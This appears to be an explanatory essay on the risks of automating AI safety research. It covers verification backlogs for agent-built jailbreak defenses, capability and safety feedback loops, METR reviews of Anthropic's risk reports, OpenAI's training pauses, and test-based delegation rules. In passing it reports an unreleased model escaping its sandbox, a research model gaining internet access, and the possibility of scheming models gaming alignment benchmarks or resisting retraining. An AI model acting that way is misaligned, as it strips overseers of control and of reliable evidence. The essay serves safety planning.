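Suppose five agents work for 16 hours, about as long as Arcadia's runs, and submit 200 training methods meant to stop jailbreaks. If an expert needs four hours to attack each one, checking them all takes 800 hours, or 20 working weeks for one person. At the hourly rates in Chen and colleagues' study, the agents cost $320 and the checking costs $120,000. If the agents did this every week, the developer would need 20 full-time experts to keep up.

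The table shows some ways to reduce the human work. The row on attacking agents assumes that the agents break 120 of the 200 methods and that a program confirms each break.

| What the developer does | Expert hours | Time for one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Has people attack all 200 methods | 800 | 20 weeks |
| Has people attack 20 methods chosen at random | 80 | 2 weeks |
| Has agents attack all 200, then people attack the 80 that survive | 320 | 8 weeks |
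| Lets the builders submit only 10 methods | 40 | 1 week |

Random sampling helps estimate how reliable the batch is, but it doesn't show which of the untested methods are fragile. If 20 of the 200 are fragile, there is an 11% chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them. Even if the sample reveals the problem, about 18 fragile methods remain among the 180 that nobody attacked.

Having agents attack each method for four hours would cost about $3,200 and save $72,000 of expert time. But people would still need eight weeks to attack the remaining methods, which include every method whose weakness the agents couldn't find.

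A limit of ten submissions also makes it harder for agents to resubmit the same method until it gets a lucky score. But the agents would probably submit the ten methods with the best benchmark scores. The developer could instead tell them to submit the methods that best survived the agents' own attacks.

If she needs only one method for her chat model, she can attack the best five in 20 hours and discard the rest. The backlog is harder to avoid when people want to use every result, as in an overall safety assessment.

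*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a large AI company. Ten thousand agents, each writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. The comparison overstates the problem, because a reviewer can test a method without reading everything its inventor wrote while developing it. But Lermen expects people to check less carefully after the first few results are good, which would weaken any of the schemes in the table.

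### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the larger problem as keeping a developer's capability frontier within its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI system the developer has built, and the safety range is how powerful a system can be before the developer no longer knows how to make it safe.

AI can raise both. In the capability feedback loop, better models speed up the research that produces still better models. In the safety feedback loop, better models speed up alignment research and help people evaluate risks and coordinate. Carlsmith argues that the safety loop must either outpace the capability loop or restrain it at every stage. For example, the safety loop could produce evidence of danger that persuades a developer to stop.

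Suppose the safety range starts six months ahead of the frontier, measured in months of progress at the rate before automation, and automation then makes capability research 1.7 times as fast. If people continue to do all the safety research at the old rate, the frontier gains 0.7 months of progress on the safety range every month and passes it in less than nine months. The lead stays at six months if agents speed up safety research by the same factor, or if the developer slows capability research to its old rate.

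Fragile safety measures can hide a shrinking lead. Suppose agents seem to make safety research 1.7 times as fast, which would keep a developer's six-month lead steady. If so many of their measures would break under attack that the true factor is 1.2, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year.

Nobody can measure the safety range this precisely, but the factor of 1.7 is a real estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, from work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

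Partly because of this estimate, all the forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The date is much less certain than the direction of the change. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their earlier models had put the chance of this much acceleration by November 2026 below 4%, and they haven't settled why those models were wrong. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

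Automation may not speed up safety research as much as capability research. Lermen argues that capability gains are easier to score and therefore easier for agents to optimize. Chen and colleagues did give their agents scores to raise, but they warn that harder failures may need long experiments. In their study, about 150 attempts at half an hour each took 75 hours of training, or 15 hours with five agents working in parallel. If each attempt took a week, the same search would take five agents 30 weeks. Safety research could therefore slow down just as it reaches the most serious problems. Capability research also needs long training runs, so the delay may affect both kinds of research.

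### How companies set the pace now

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

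Limited capability is a poor long-term reason for confidence, because the limits disappear as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

METR's reviews of a separate risk, from AI that automates research, show how quickly this can happen. In May, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, partly because other evidence showed that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in key fields. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the catastrophic risk from July's models as low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

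OpenAI has paused some of its capability work twice. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the pause followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and came after a research model gained limited internet access. It covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models.

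During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

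Automated safety research needs something closer to the reviews than to the pauses. Both pauses followed a containment failure, not a finding that safety research had fallen behind. The second lasted 11 days, too short for even one round of the chat-model plan.

### Tying delegation to test results

A developer could decide in advance which verification results would let agents take on more of the research. For jailbreak defenses, her rule might look like this:

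- Each month, the agents submit only as many methods as people and attacking agents can test that month.
- Every three months, reviewers receive 20 papers about models with planted weak spots. If they catch at least 18, the monthly limit can double, provided there are enough people and agents to do the testing. If they catch fewer than 14, it halves.
- Each result expires after three months, or sooner if a stronger model becomes available to builders or attackers.
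- If testing falls behind, the developer stops training her next model until it catches up.

Stopping the next model's training is essential because otherwise a failed test slows only the safety work. The expiry date matters because attackers improve quickly. Lermen combines two published trends to estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, doubles about every 3.7 months. On that estimate, when a six-month-old result was produced, AI developers had about a third as much effective compute as they have now.

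If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted weak spots, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is 68% to 99%, so they may still miss nearly a third. If they catch 90 of 100, the interval narrows to 82% to 95%, but making 100 convincing papers takes much more work.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a similar blind test, in which safety researchers try to find the flaws in faulty AI outputs or a faulty model. Its author now thinks the test mostly doesn't work as designed. The essay also suggests governance may need to set a limit just before AI systems take over the research.

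Such a rule is much harder to write for a more powerful model that might be scheming. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence before anyone tries to certify that a model is safe.

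Someone other than the developer should probably decide whether the conditions have been met, since the developer has a commercial interest in passing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic's evidence weakens this objection somewhat, but METR can't stop a training run through criticism alone.

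### What slowing would cost

A company that slows capability development on its own may lose ground to rivals that don't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes one response, which would require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each agreed capability threshold. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't define the threshold or the criteria for passing. Until there is a shared rule, companies may keep accelerating even when their leaders want to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow capability growth.

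Slowing down also delays the good that the next models would do, including in medicine and in safety research. For example, a developer who had stopped at the March models on the SusVibes leaderboard would have had much worse defenders than one using the September models.

But better models need stronger safety measures too, and people may not have time to test them. Starting in early December 2026, about five six-week rounds like the chat model's would fit before July 2027, and about nine before the end of 2027. Measures for AI that can replace the best researchers would be much harder to test than a jailbreak defense. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, so a company that hurries to stay ahead might not keep its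 lead for long.

The possible losses are also unequal. An unnecessary pause delays the benefits, although a company that pauses alone may lose its lead for good. Lermen argues that if a strongly superhuman model is misaligned, developers may be unable to retrain it, replace it or return to an earlier version. Even a modest chance of that would justify a delay of months, provided the developer used the time to test its safety measures and its main rivals also slowed down.

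There is much less reason to slow only the delegation of safety research. Holding back the agents on a problem such as hallucination, where nobody is searching for failures, delays useful fixes and does little to make the model safer. Agents can also keep proposing designs for a monitor meant to restrain a more capable successor while the developer waits to build that successor.
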